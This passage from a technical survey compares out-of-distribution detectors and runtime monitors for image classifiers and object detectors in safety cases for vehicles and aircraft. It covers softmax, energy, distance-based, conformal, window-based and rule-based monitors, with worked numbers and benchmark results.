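- The maximum softmax probability (MSP), which Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed as a baseline in 2016, is max_k p_k. A low value raises the alarm.
- The maximum logit is max_k z_k. Again, a low value raises the alarm.
- The energy score is E = −log Σ_k exp(z_k). Here a high value raises the alarm.

Suppose a classifier with three classes produces the logits (10, 2, 1) for one image and (4, −4, −5) for another. The top probability is 0.9995 both times, because the second set is the first with 6 subtracted from every logit, and the softmax cancels any constant added to every logit. The energies are about −10.0 and −4.0, so a threshold of −7 would accept the first image and reject the second.

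The energy score keeps the overall level of the logits, which the softmax discards. The two scores are related by log(MSP) = maximum logit + E, so MSP measures only how far the top logit is above the rest. Keeping the level helps when an unfamiliar image contains few of the features the network responds to, so that all its logits are low but one is still clearly the highest. It can also prevent false alarms on familiar images that fit two classes. For example, logits of (10, 10, 1) give an MSP of only 0.5, but an energy of −10.7, which looks normal.

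Energy doesn't help if the unfamiliar image produces high logits. *Retrieval-Augmented Prompt for OOD Detection* (2025) describes the score as based on a theoretical link between an input's energy and its likelihood under the training distribution. Ordinary training does little to enforce that link, because the usual loss, cross-entropy, depends only on the softmax probabilities and doesn't change if all the logits for an image rise or fall by the same amount. A safety case that uses energy therefore needs test evidence that unfamiliar inputs have lower logits than familiar ones.

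### ODIN, ReAct and OpenMax

ODIN first divides the logits by a temperature T:

p_k(x; T) = exp(z_k / T) / Σⱼ exp(z_j / T)

Then it shifts every pixel by a small amount ε in the direction that raises the top probability, and runs the network again on the altered image x̃:

x̃ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ log max_k p_k(x; T))

The score is the top probability for x̃ at the same temperature. ODIN relies on the shift raising this score more for familiar images than for unfamiliar ones.

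The temperature spreads out scores that the ordinary softmax squeezes together near 1. With three classes, a lead of 8 over both other logits and a lead of 12 give top probabilities less than 0.001 apart. At T = 10, the top probabilities are 0.53 and 0.62. But no temperature can separate the logits (10, 2, 1) from (4, −4, −5), because they differ only by a constant shift of 6, which the softmax cancels.

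The pixel shift requires a backward pass and a second forward pass, which lengthens the response time. Someone also has to choose ε, usually with OOD examples. *Unified Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (Averly and Chao, 2023) left ODIN out of its main comparison for this reason.

In the layer just before the logits, ReAct replaces every activation above a cap c with c. It then recomputes the logits and usually uses their energy as the score. Clipping is meant to help because unfamiliar inputs can push a few activations abnormally high, which inflates the logits and makes the input look familiar. Averly and Chao note that clipping can change the classifier's accuracy. An engineer can avoid this by using the clipped activations only for the score and the original ones for the prediction.

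OpenMax adds an "unknown" class to the softmax. For each known class, the developer averages the logits of correctly classified training images and fits a distribution to the largest distances between those images' logits and the average. At run time, OpenMax lowers each of the highest logits according to how extreme the input's distance from that class's average is, and gives the amount removed to the unknown class. It then computes probabilities over the K known classes and the unknown class, and raises an alarm if "unknown" has the highest probability or if the highest probability is too low.

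### Results on near and far OOD

Averly and Chao compared five scores (MSP, maximum logit, energy and two that also use features or gradients) on several ImageNet classifiers and eight sets of images with new classes. No score was best for every classifier. MSP tended to fall behind on the most accurate classifiers, but of the five scores it let through the fewest unfamiliar images on a classifier built from CLIP.

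More accurate classifiers generally made new classes easier to detect. In one exception, a newer training recipe with more image alterations and softened labels made a ResNet-50, a standard image network, more accurate, but its filter then accepted more unfamiliar images.

More recent results on the OpenOOD datasets also show no clear advantage for the newer scores. Li, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, mixed familiar and unfamiliar test images. They counted an error when a filter accepted either a familiar image that the model had misclassified or any unfamiliar image. The table gives the error rate among accepted images (lower is better), averaged over thresholds that accept anywhere from none to all of the familiar images.

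| Score | CIFAR-100, near OOD | CIFAR-100, far OOD | ImageNet, near OOD | ImageNet, far OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 20.3% | 36.8% | 24.1% | 9.8% |
| Maximum logit | 20.4% | 34.6% | 30.3% | 15.7% |
| Energy | 20.6% | 34.6% | 35.6% | 21.4% |
| ODIN | 22.0% | 35.9% | 32.2% | 19.2% |
| ReAct | 21.4% | 33.6% | 29.1% | 13.2% |
| OpenMax | 26.4% | 44.5% | 40.5% | 24.8% |

The near and far columns aren't comparable, because the error rate depends on how many unfamiliar images each test contains. MSP is best in three of the four columns and ReAct in the other. The measure favors MSP because it also counts errors on familiar images, which MSP is good at finding. On the other hand, ODIN and ReAct benefited because the researchers tuned the methods with OOD validation images, which a real developer may not have.

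Combining scores helped only a little. Li, Sha and colleagues required each input to pass one threshold on MSP and another on a second score. They measured F1, which balances the share of accepted answers that are correct against the share of familiar images that are both accepted and correctly classified. Adding one of the other five scores in the table raised F1 by at most 0.15 points on near OOD and 1.7 points on far OOD. These gains are optimistic because they come from the best thresholds for the test data.

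Thresholds also transferred badly. A ReAct threshold for a CIFAR-100 classifier, chosen using CIFAR-10 images as the unfamiliar inputs, had an F1 of 24.9 when tested on handwritten digits. The best threshold for the digits had an F1 of 30.3. An engineer who tunes a filter on one kind of unfamiliar input therefore can't assume that the threshold will suit another.

These combined measures don't show how many unfamiliar images a filter accepts. In a 2025 paper that tested classifiers on dogs the classifiers had never seen, Li, Lu and colleagues reported FPR95 as the share of OOD images accepted. For a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, MSP accepted 77% of a near-OOD set and 66% of a far-OOD set of textures. The maximum logit did slightly worse on the near-OOD set (80%) and clearly better on the far-OOD set (54%). For a very large network pre-trained on internet-scale data, the near- and far-OOD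 figures fell to 56% and 48% for MSP, and 45% and 34% for the maximum logit. A filter that misses a third of far-OOD images is still weak evidence for a safety case.

Near-OOD results may be worse still when the unfamiliar images come from the same source as the familiar ones. In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) searched ImageNet's own validation set for images whose subject belongs to none of its 1,000 classes. They found 655, including a fish called a Denison barb that ImageNet labels as an electric ray. They tested 21 detectors, including MSP, maximum logit, energy and ReAct, on eight classifiers trained or fine-tuned on ImageNet. The best combination, which used a distance between features, still accepted 64% of the 655 images when it accepted 95% of familiar ones. Other benchmarks take their unfamiliar images from other sources, so a detector can score well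 by reacting to a change of style instead of a new class.

Classifiers with a narrow subject pose a similar problem. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) studies networks that are trained on a single domain, such as images of tissue or rock, and then shown new classes from that domain. The energy score's average AUROC was between 0.73 and 0.77 in the settings the paper compares, and the paper calls the problem largely unsolved. Showing a traffic-sign classifier a new sign is closer to this case than to showing an ImageNet classifier a texture.

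### A score from the network that fails

MSP, maximum logit and energy all depend on the logits, which the last layer computes from the network's features. If an unfamiliar sign produces the same features as a familiar one, it also gets the same logits and scores, so no threshold can separate the two. ReAct and OpenMax have the same limit. ODIN can in principle separate the two signs, because its pixel shift also depends on the earlier layers, but those layers belong to the same network.

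Li, Lu and colleagues trained a small network to tell cars from trucks and then gave it pictures of dogs. It labelled many of the dogs as trucks, and its confidence on dogs overlapped completely with its confidence on real trucks. A filter that relies on this confidence misses exactly those errors that the network makes with high confidence, so the filter's failures are not independent of the network's.

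The dogs illustrate the paper's wrong-question argument, that uncertainty about the label is a poor guide to whether an input came from another distribution. Classifiers trained on ImageNet showed the mismatch in both directions:

- Familiar inputs can be uncertain. Many ImageNet images show objects from several classes, and the scores separated these images from a near-OOD set with an AUROC of only about 0.6. Energy should cope with ties between classes in theory, but this result suggests that the advantage is small in practice.
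- Unfamiliar inputs can be certain. On pictures of striped textures, all the output-based scores did about as well as chance.

Li, Lu and colleagues also argue that the usual remedies leave the mismatch in place. One remedy is to combine many networks or model the uncertainty in a network's parameters, but that uncertainty shrinks as familiar training data accumulate, even though unfamiliar inputs remain just as possible. Another is outlier exposure, which trains the network to be uncertain on a chosen set of OOD images. It improved detection on most of their new-class tests but cut accuracy by more than 10% on altered images of known classes.

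They also tried adding an "other" class, training a classifier on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "other". It classified bottles and cans as "other", but not hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines.

How much of the error is unavoidable depends on the network. To estimate it, Li, Lu and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar images, whereas a real detector has no unfamiliar images to train on. Even with their largest network, the classifier's AUROC was below 0.95 on a near-OOD set. *MOOD* (2026) applies a similar test to networks that predict the properties of materials. In three of five tasks, the trained classifier's AUROC was about 0.5, no better than chance, so the features held no usable signal for any detector. In the other two, it reached only 0.60.

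Some of the failures in the literature come from faulty tests. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) reports that one benchmark's OOD set included a class the model had been trained on. Correcting this error raised the AUROC from 0.326 to 0.911. The paper still treats its finding as complementary to the wrong-question argument, since a clean benchmark does not remove the underlying mismatch.

The strongest reply is Guérin and colleagues' earlier view, shared by Averly and Chao, that a monitor should reject wrong answers. For this purpose, it makes sense to measure uncertainty about the label. Of the five scores Averly and Chao tested, MSP was the best at finding familiar images that the classifier had misclassified, whichever classifier they used. It was also generally the best at separating right from wrong answers on images in a changed style. *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal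 Failure Detection* (2026) likewise cites studies in which methods designed for OOD detection did worse at finding a model's errors.

The reply has two weaknesses. First, a dog labelled "truck" is a wrong answer as well as an unfamiliar input, so a filter that misses it also fails when judged by errors. Second, even the best score accepts many errors. On ImageNet-R, which shows known classes in unusual styles, Averly and Chao's ResNet-50 was right on 36.2% of images, and MSP accepted 71.6%. MSP therefore accepted wrong answers on at least 35% of all the images, even if it accepted every correct one.

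*The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) supports the safety engineer's view that an alarm should be raised even when the model's answer is right by luck. Output-based filters are also poorly suited to raising such alarms. In *ImageNet-OOD* (2023), seven detectors could not reject most images of new classes without also rejecting many correctly classified images of known classes in altered conditions. Their alarms therefore do not show which kind of shift has occurred.

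In a safety case, maximum softmax probability (MSP) is reasonable evidence that a system will catch some of its low-confidence mistakes on the classes of sign it was trained on, but poor evidence that it will detect a new class of sign.

### Objects that never receive a score

A classifier always produces logits for the image it is given, but an object detector has to find the objects first. *Introspection of DNN-based Perception Functions in Automated Driving Systems* (Yatbaz, Dianati and Woodman) describes how Faster R-CNN, a common design, does this. One part of the network proposes regions that may contain an object, another classifies each region, and a final step removes overlapping boxes that seem to show the same object.

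An output-based filter usually scores the boxes left after the detector's final step. If the network never proposes a region around a pedestrian, there are no logits for that pedestrian and the filter has nothing to reject. The filter also has nothing to reject if the network dismisses the region as background, or if the final step removes the pedestrian's box as a duplicate of a neighbour's.

Test results can leave out the objects that the network fails to detect. Suppose 100 people in wheelchairs cross in front of a car whose network has never seen a wheelchair. The network draws boxes around 80 of them, and the filter flags 76 of those boxes. A test that counts only boxes gives a detection rate of 95%, but the system has raised an alarm for only 76% of the people. The other 24 are the 20 people without boxes and the 4 whose boxes the filter did not flag.

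*SAM3-O2D2* (2026) checks boxes after the object detector has drawn them, using a separate image model to test whether an object of the predicted class is there. Some of its failures began with the object detector, which had predicted the wrong class or drawn a box around nothing. A second model can catch such mistakes, but checking existing boxes cannot recover an object the detector missed.

When a filter rejects a classifier's label, the system should not trust the label, but it is safer to keep the bounding box and treat its contents as an unknown obstacle. If the car deleted the box, it could lose track of a real obstacle just because it didn't recognise it.

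To find objects that the detector gave no box, a monitor must use something other than the boxes. Semantic segmentation assigns a class to every pixel, so each visible part of an object gets a score, though the network may still assign the wrong class with high confidence. Yatbaz and colleagues also describe monitors that look for disagreement, for example between object detection and tracking. Such a monitor would raise an alarm if a pedestrian who had a box in the last few frames suddenly had none. It would miss a pedestrian the network had never detected, unless another sensor or algorithm had picked them up.

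## Wrappers trained on in-distribution data

A wrapper that reads the camera image directly can raise an alarm on a frame in which the object detector has drawn no boxes. Safety engineers tend to favour wrappers trained only on in-distribution data, because the safety argument then concerns a dataset that the developers hold and an assessor can inspect. If a wrapper also trains on out-of-distribution examples, the safety case has to argue that the developers anticipated every kind of out-of-distribution input.

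Such a detector treats everything in its training set as normal and anything far from it as abnormal, so the set has to be complete and clean. Gaps in the set cause false alarms. If a car's training routes had no tunnels, the detector may raise an alarm in every tunnel, even if the pedestrian network works well there. Missed detections are usually worse, and they happen when the set contains images it shouldn't. If a few hundred night images slip into a set meant to contain only daylight, the detector may accept night frames, although the pedestrian network was trained on too few of them to be reliable. The detector and the pedestrian network can then fail on the same frames, even if they share no code, because they were trained on the same data.

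In *Towards Improving Confidence in Autonomous Vehicle Software*, Aslansefat, Kabir and colleagues explicitly assume that the dataset for their traffic-sign monitor covers most situations, has perfect labels and is fairly balanced between classes. Hodge and colleagues expect the safety argument to address robustness as well as these properties of the data.

Developers can also clean the data. Dario and colleagues removed the 4,344 runway images that lay outside their ODD before training. Guérin and colleagues found that monitors improved when they removed the training samples the model got wrong. The second method changes what counts as normal, from inputs like the training data to inputs like those the model handled correctly. It also makes the monitor specific to one version of the model.

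### Distances and boundaries

The Mahalanobis distance measures how far an input x lies from the average training input μ, relative to how much the training data vary in that direction:

D²(x) = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

Here x is a list of features, such as an embedding or a few image properties. Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each feature varies and how pairs of features vary together.

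Suppose two uncorrelated features have means of 0 and variances of 4 and 0.25. The points (2, 0) and (0, 2) are both at a Euclidean distance of 2 from the mean, but the first is one standard deviation away and the second is four. Their squared Mahalanobis distances are therefore 2²/4 = 1 and 2²/0.25 = 16. If the data are Gaussian, about 61% of ID inputs have a squared Mahalanobis distance of at least 1, but only about 0.03% have one of at least 16.

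The covariance matrix also helps detect unusual combinations of values. Suppose brightness and saturation each have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.9. An image that is 1.5 standard deviations above average on both has a squared distance of about 2.4. An image that is 1.5 above on one and 1.5 below on the other has a squared distance of 45, although neither value is unusual on its own.

The method works best when the training data form a single cloud. Data from both day and night form two clouds, and the mean falls between them, at a brightness that perhaps no training image had. The detector would score an image at that mean as perfectly normal. Fitting a separate mean to each cloud solves this if the developers know where the clouds are. The method also needs a lot of data when embeddings are large, since a covariance matrix for 1,000 features has 500,500 separate entries to estimate.

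A nearest-neighbour detector makes no assumption about the shape of the data. It stores a reference set of training examples and scores an input by, for instance, its average distance to the k closest ones. An input that falls in the empty space between day and night images therefore correctly gets a high score. Averaging over several neighbours also limits the damage from contamination, because one stray night image in the reference set is not enough to give all night images low scores. The detector can log the closest stored images with the alarm for an investigator to examine.

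The drawback is the memory and computation needed to store and search the reference set. A million embeddings of 512 numbers, at four bytes each, take up about 2 GB, and comparing every frame with all of them at 20 frames a second requires computing 20 million distances a second. Cai and Koutsoukos (2020), in *Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, consider it infeasible to store the training set in a real vehicle. That judgment seems too strong for compact embeddings on a modern computer, but reasonable for raw images.

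One-class methods replace the stored examples with a boundary. Support vector data description (SVDD) looks for the smallest hypersphere, with centre c and radius R, that encloses most of the training data. The deep version trains a neural network φ, with weights W, to map the training examples z₁ to z_n as close to c as possible:

minimise over W: (1/n) Σᵢ ‖φ(zᵢ; W) − c‖² + (λ/2) Σ_ℓ ‖W_ℓ‖²

The first term is the average squared distance from the centre. The second penalises large weights in each layer ℓ, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. At run time the score is the squared distance of the new input from c, so the detector needs one pass through the network and no reference set.

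This objective has a trivial solution, in which the network maps every input to c and the detector never raises an alarm. If the network has bias terms, training could reach this solution by setting the weights to zero and producing c from the biases alone. Developers therefore leave out bias terms and bounded activation functions, and fix c at the network's average output before this training starts. The objective also doesn't distinguish contaminated examples from the rest, so training draws them towards c too.

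### Ranges for image properties

In *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components*, Torens, Jünger and colleagues (2025) use features that people can understand. They consider an air taxi whose camera checks that nobody is standing on the landing pad. After interviewing experts on machine perception, they chose four properties and scaled each from 0 to 1.

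| Property | How the monitor computes it | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness | Mean greyscale value, divided by 255 | Under- or overexposure |
| Saturation | Mean of the saturation channel, divided by 255 | Haze |
| Entropy | −Σ p(i) log₂ p(i), divided by its maximum of 8, where p(i) is the share of pixels with grey value i | Low contrast |
| Edge content | Share of pixels with a value of 25 or more after an edge-detecting filter | Changes in visual complexity |

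The monitor computes the properties of every training image and fits each property with a beta distribution, a flexible curve defined from 0 to 1. The developers then choose a quantile beyond which there are too few training images to trust the network. The simplest rule rejects an image if any property is out of range. If each range excludes 1% of ID images, the four checks together reject between 1% and 4% of them. Torens and colleagues also use the Mahalanobis distance across all the properties, which can detect unusual combinations of values.

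An alarm that means "too dark" is far easier to act on than one that means "far from the centre of a hypersphere". But the properties contain little information about what the image shows. Rearranging an image's pixels doesn't change its brightness, saturation or entropy, and a person in a wheelchair on the landing pad would barely affect any of the four properties. The checks are therefore useful mainly for detecting covariate shifts such as darkness and haze.

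It is also unclear which properties to monitor. *Ensuring Safety of Deep Learning Components Using Improved Image-Level Property Selection* (Hartmann, Rüter and Jünger, 2025) describes a process for choosing them and shows that a monitor using the chosen properties can filter out images that violate the ODD or that the model handles badly. Another approach replaces readable properties with features that are harder to interpret but contain more information about content. For example, *Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in AD* (Keser et al., 2025) uses foundation-model embeddings to monitor driving images.

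### From a score to a p-value

A distance of 16 means little until someone decides how large a distance is acceptable. Inductive conformal anomaly detection uses held-out ID data to make that decision, and it comes with a guarantee about false alarms. Cai and Koutsoukos apply it to vehicles as follows:

1. Split the ID data into a proper training set and a calibration set of n examples.
2. Train the detector on the proper training set. Its score, called the nonconformity score α, can be any of the distances above or an autoencoder's reconstruction error.
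3. Compute and store the score of every calibration example.
4. At run time, compute the new input's score and its p-value, which is the share of calibration scores that are at least as high: p = |{i : αᵢ ≥ α_new}| / n.
5. Raise an alarm if p is below a chosen limit ε.

For example, if 12 of 2,040 calibration images score at least as high as the new frame, p is about 0.006, and a detector with ε = 0.01 raises an alarm.

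The guarantee requires the new input and the calibration examples to be exchangeable, meaning that their joint distribution does not depend on their order. The new score is then equally likely to take any rank among the calibration scores, so the probability of a false alarm is at most about ε, whatever the score measures.

The false-alarm rate can differ noticeably from ε when the calibration set is small. In one of their experiments, Cai and Koutsoukos had 127 calibration images. A new ID input has a 1 in 128 chance of scoring higher than all of them, which makes p zero and triggers an alarm at any ε. The false-alarm rate therefore can't go below 0.8%. A common correction adds one to both the count and n. This restores the guarantee, but ε = 0.001 then needs at least 1,000 calibration examples, and with only 127 the detector would never raise an alarm.

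Dario and colleagues split their images into training and validation sets by runway, because pictures of the same runway are too similar to count as separate evidence. The same applies to calibration. If frames from one drive go into both the training and calibration sets, the calibration scores may come out too low, and ordinary frames from a new drive will then cause more false alarms than ε allows.

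The guarantee does not limit missed detections. A detector that gave every image a random score would satisfy it, with a false-alarm rate and a detection rate both equal to ε. The false-alarm rate is also an average over all ID inputs. If 1% of ordinary frames come from tunnels, a detector with ε = 0.01 could raise an alarm on every tunnel frame and no other ordinary frame and still satisfy the guarantee.

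### Adding up evidence over frames

For video, even 1% of frames is usually too many false alarms, so Cai and Koutsoukos combine p-values in a martingale, which behaves like the capital of a gambler who bets that the p-values will be small. The capital starts at 1, and each frame multiplies it by a factor that depends on its p-value:

M = Πᵢ η pᵢ^(η − 1), with η between 0 and 1

If the p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, as they should be for ID data, the factor averages 1 and the bet is fair. With η = 0.5, a p-value of 0.01 multiplies the capital by 5, and a p-value of 0.5 multiplies it by about 0.71. Starting from 1, the capital grows to 625 after four frames at 0.01 and shrinks to 0.25 after four frames at 0.5. Cai and Koutsoukos average M over all values of η to avoid having to choose one. If the p-values are also independent, the capital has at most a 1 in 100 chance of ever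 reaching 100 on ID data.

Consecutive video frames are not independent. One ordinary frame in 20 has a p-value of 0.05 or less, and if the scene hardly changes, the next nine frames will have nearly the same p-value. With η = 0.5, ten frames at 0.05 multiply the capital by 3,125. If the frames were independent, the capital would reach that level in at most one run in 3,125, but with video it could do so whenever the camera stays on a mildly unusual scene.

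Cai and Koutsoukos acknowledge that the martingale keeps growing on time-correlated frames even when all of them are in-distribution, so their SVDD detector uses only the last N frames. They assume that frames over such a short time differ mainly by random noise, but accept that the p-values may still be dependent. The threshold on M is therefore set by trial and error, and the conformal guarantee does not cover the alarm the driver receives.

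Their second detector doesn't have to wait for more frames, because it computes N p-values from each frame using a variational autoencoder, a network that can produce many slightly different reconstructions of one image. But any harmless oddity in the frame affects all N reconstructions. In one ordinary run, the autoencoder reconstructed a speed-limit sign badly, and the score rose until the car had passed the sign.

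They tested both detectors in CARLA, a driving simulator, on a car that had to brake for a stopped vehicle about 100 metres ahead. A network estimated the distance from camera images. It had been trained with simulated rain settings from 0 to 20, and the rain affected only the images, not tyre grip. In one run with heavier rain, the distance estimate was wrong by almost 11 metres, compared with an average error of 0.56 metres in testing, and the car crashed.

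Rain went above the training range in 92 of the 200 runs, and both detectors raised an alarm in all 92. They raised false alarms in at most 2 of the other 108 runs, depending on the settings. On average, the alarm came 12 to 21 frames (about 0.6 to 1 second) after the rain passed 20. At its starting speed of 90 to 100 km/h, the car covers 15 to 29 metres in that time. Each run stopped at the first alarm, so the experiment doesn't show how many crashes a fallback would have prevented.

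The sample is also small for a safety claim. By the rule of three, no false alarms in 108 runs is compatible with a rate of up to 2.8% per run. The one ordinary run that Cai and Koutsoukos describe in detail lasted seven seconds. If every run were that long, a 2.8% rate would mean a false alarm about every four minutes. They chose the thresholds by searching for an average delay below 25 frames and mention no separate runs for that search, so the results may be somewhat optimistic.

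The SVDD detector took about 2.2 milliseconds per frame, less than the distance network took. The autoencoder took 37 milliseconds with ten reconstructions and 75 with twenty. A new frame arrived every 50 milliseconds, so the autoencoder could not have kept up with twenty reconstructions on the computer used, although the paper describes both methods as fast enough for real time.

New kinds of object are harder to detect than rain. Koutsoukos's slides, *Assurance Monitoring in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, describe a test on airport images. The training and calibration data contained aeroplanes and ground vehicles, and the unknown class was people, whom an airport monitor most needs to detect. A combination of the two detectors reached an AUROC of about 0.85.

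In another experiment, Cai and Koutsoukos used black lines painted on the road to mislead a self-driving network. The detectors raised an alarm in all 105 runs, but the car crashed in only 69 of them. Lin, Kaur and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios*, argue that OOD detection has limited use because unfamiliar inputs don't always lead to unsafe behaviour, and propose monitoring safety directly. For the painted lines, that could mean predicting whether the car will leave its lane. This would address the needless alarms that Haider and colleagues found with their robot arm, but the predictions would have to be reliable on unfamiliar inputs.

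### Comparing a window with the training data

A detector that scores single inputs can't catch a change that is visible only across a batch, such as a thousand frames in a row from the darkest tenth of the training range. Aslansefat, Sorokos and colleagues (2020) introduced SafeML, which looks for such changes by collecting recent inputs in a buffer and comparing their distribution with that of the training data.

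For each feature, it computes the empirical cumulative distribution function F(x), the share of values at or below x. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance is the largest vertical gap between the two curves:

D = max over x of |F_train(x) − F_run(x)|

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance D is the largest gap between the cumulative distribution curves of the training data and the recent data. If 60% of training images but 90% of recent ones have a brightness below 0.5, D is at least 0.3. The Kuiper distance is the sum of the largest gaps in each direction. The Wasserstein distance is the area between the curves, so it also reflects how far the values have moved. If the distance is small, the system accepts the classifier's output. If it is moderately large, the system collects more data, and if it is very large, a person or another controller takes over.

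SafeML also uses the distance to estimate the classifier's accuracy without labels, but the estimate can be far too high. On a simple artificial dataset, a linear classifier's accuracy was as low as 51%, while the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance gave an estimate of 77% and another distance gave 99%. Aslansefat and colleagues found a correlation between distance and accuracy in their experiments, but a safety case would need evidence that it holds for the system in question.

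The first version did not check whether a distance could have arisen by chance. The later version for traffic signs checks this with a bootstrap, which recomputes the distance on 1,000 random resamples and discards results that are not statistically significant. It compares images pixel by pixel in each colour, using a buffer of 15 images. The monitor uses the classifier's labels for these images to select which class's training data to compare them with, so it is less independent of the classifier than a wrapper that uses only the input.

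A larger buffer can detect smaller shifts but takes longer to fill. With 15 independent samples and a large training set, D exceeds about 0.34 by chance in one test out of 20, so only large shifts can be distinguished from chance. With 1,500 samples, the window size in one of the original experiments, that threshold falls to about 0.035. At ten frames a second, 15 frames take 1.5 seconds to collect, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 21 metres. Collecting 1,500 frames takes two and a half minutes, during which the car travels about two kilometres.

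A long window can miss a short event. If 30 of 1,500 samples are strange, they can change D by at most 0.02, which is well within the range of chance. Aslansefat and colleagues found that one kind of attack in network traffic had too few samples to produce a meaningful difference. In their traffic-sign paper, they accept that buffering may handle sudden shifts poorly and that the method is unusable when the driver has too little time to decide. Window tests are better suited to slow changes, such as the growth of plants around a farm robot.

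*Keep your Distance* (2022), a paper on choosing thresholds and the number of samples, notes that SafeML leaves the user to set the minimum distance. *Q-SafeML* (2025) still describes threshold tuning as a challenge, though it mentions methods for automating it. *Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance* (2025) reports that DIN SPEC 92005, a German standards document on uncertainty in machine learning, cites SafeML. A developer can use that citation to justify considering SafeML, but still needs data from the actual system to justify a particular window and threshold.

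## Rule-based and formally verified monitors

A conformal wrapper limits false alarms on average, but its individual alarms cannot be traced to a written requirement. Monitors that apply explicit rules provide this traceability, and some also come with a mathematical proof. Rule-based and verified monitors may check the conditions in which the system operates, the facts its perception reports, the values inside its network, or the motion it plans, and a proof about one of these does not cover the others.

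### Operating conditions

Dario and colleagues built an ODD monitor for a camera-based landing aid. The monitor uses the aircraft's position and attitude, which GPS and an inertial sensor could supply, rather than the content of the image. It accepts an image only if six values are in range.

| Value | Accepted range |
|---|---|
| Distance along the approach | 0.08 to 3 nautical miles |
| Vertical path angle | −3.8° to −2.2° |
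| Lateral path angle | −4° to 4° |
| Roll | −10° to 10° |
| Pitch | −8° to 0° |
| Yaw | −10° to 10° |

The limits on position form a cone that narrows towards the runway. The aircraft has to be roughly 210 to 370 metres high at 3 nautical miles (5,556 metres), and roughly 6 to 10 metres high at 0.08 nautical miles (148 metres).

An engineer can prove that the code accepts an image exactly when all six readings are in range. A claim about the aircraft's true state requires a bound on sensor error. If the roll reading can be wrong by 0.5°, the monitor must reject readings beyond 9.5° to guarantee a true roll within 10°. The readings and the image must also come from the same moment.

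The cone is only part of the ODD that Dario and colleagues defined. The runway must also have distinctive markings and be fully visible, the aircraft must be inside the cone of only one runway, and the landing must take place in clear daylight without fog or rain. Their monitor checks none of these conditions. With a map of runways, it could check whether the aircraft is also inside a second cone. Cones can overlap because each is about 780 metres wide at its far end, and parallel runways can be closer together than that. Fog is harder to check for because the dataset has no information on weather or lighting. When the researchers added artificial fog, blur and noise to the test images, the position and attitude data stayed the same, so the monitor could not react.

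Rules that check data from other sensors are most useful for limits that images don't show. *Towards Rigorous Design of OoD Detectors* (Cheng, Wu and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a car approved only for Munich. A detector that learns from images is unlikely to tell a street in Munich from one in another German city, but a rule can easily check whether the car's GPS position is inside the city boundary.

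### Facts reported by perception

Some monitors apply rules to what neural networks report about an image. Kirchheim, Gonschorek and Ortmeier (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Logical Reasoning*, trained three separate networks on German traffic signs. One reports the class of sign, one the colour and one the shape. Traffic law fixes the colour and shape of each sign, so they wrote one rule for each of the 43 classes. The rule for stop signs is:

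is_a(z, stop sign) → has_colour(z, red) ∧ has_shape(z, octagon)

Here z is the set of three reports, → means "implies" and ∧ means "and". The reports (stop sign, red, octagon) satisfy the rule, but (stop sign, blue, octagon) break it. The reports (speed limit 30, red, octagon) satisfy the stop-sign rule because it applies only to stop signs, but they break the speed-limit rule. Of the 1,720 possible combinations of class, colour and shape, only 43 satisfy every rule.

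The monitor raises an alarm if the combination of the three networks' outputs breaks a rule. If the combination is valid, the monitor then uses a weighted sum of the networks' confidence scores, because an unfamiliar image can still produce consistent outputs.

An alarm proves that the networks' reports contradict the rules. If the rules are true of every in-distribution sign, the input is OOD or at least one network is wrong. The second possibility is common. In a test on photographs of primates, Kirchheim and colleagues took rules from an existing hierarchy of concepts, such as "every gibbon is a lesser ape" and "no ape is a monkey". These rules hold for every primate, yet the monitor rejected some in-distribution photographs. The network that names the species had misclassified 46.8% of these rejected photographs, compared with 18.6% of all in-distribution photographs. For the other 53.2%,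 the species was right, so at least one of the networks that report broader groups must have been wrong.

The absence of an alarm shows only that the reports are consistent. If the class network reads "speed limit 30" as "speed limit 80", the monitor raises no alarm, because both signs are round with a red border. It also raises no alarm if the network classifies a new warning sign as a known one with the same shape and colours.

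Kirchheim and colleagues prove that adding a rule can only shrink the set of valid combinations. They conclude that adding rules and concepts makes the system reject more inputs, which makes it less usable but not less safe. This conclusion holds only if rejecting an input is always safe. In the drone experiment by Guerin and colleagues, needless rejections sometimes left the drone without a safe place to land.

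*Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection with Markov Logic Networks* (Kirchheim and Ortmeier, 2025) measured how much the rules detect on their own. On traffic signs, the strict check had an AUROC of 0.86 against unrelated images such as rooms, landscapes and random noise. The check answers only yes or no, so its detection rate is about 72 percentage points above its false-alarm rate. If false alarms are rare, it misses more than a quarter of these images. None of the test sets consisted of unfamiliar traffic signs.

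The check also depends on the networks making mistakes independently. Kirchheim and Ortmeier repeated the test with one shared network with three output layers, which would save computation in a car. The AUROC fell from 0.86 to 0.48, slightly worse than chance. Combining the strict rules with the networks' confidence scores gave 0.57, although the scores alone reached 0.99. Such a large drop suggests that the shared network also gave contradictory outputs for many ordinary signs.

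One alternative to strict rules is a Markov logic network, which gives each rule a weight learned from in-distribution data. The outlier score is −Σ wᵢφᵢ(x), where φᵢ(x) is 1 if input x satisfies rule i and 0 if it doesn't. In one example, the networks classified a sign as a stop sign but not as an octagon, which broke a rule and raised the score by about 4.89, the rule's weight. An investigator can therefore see how much each rule contributed to an alarm.

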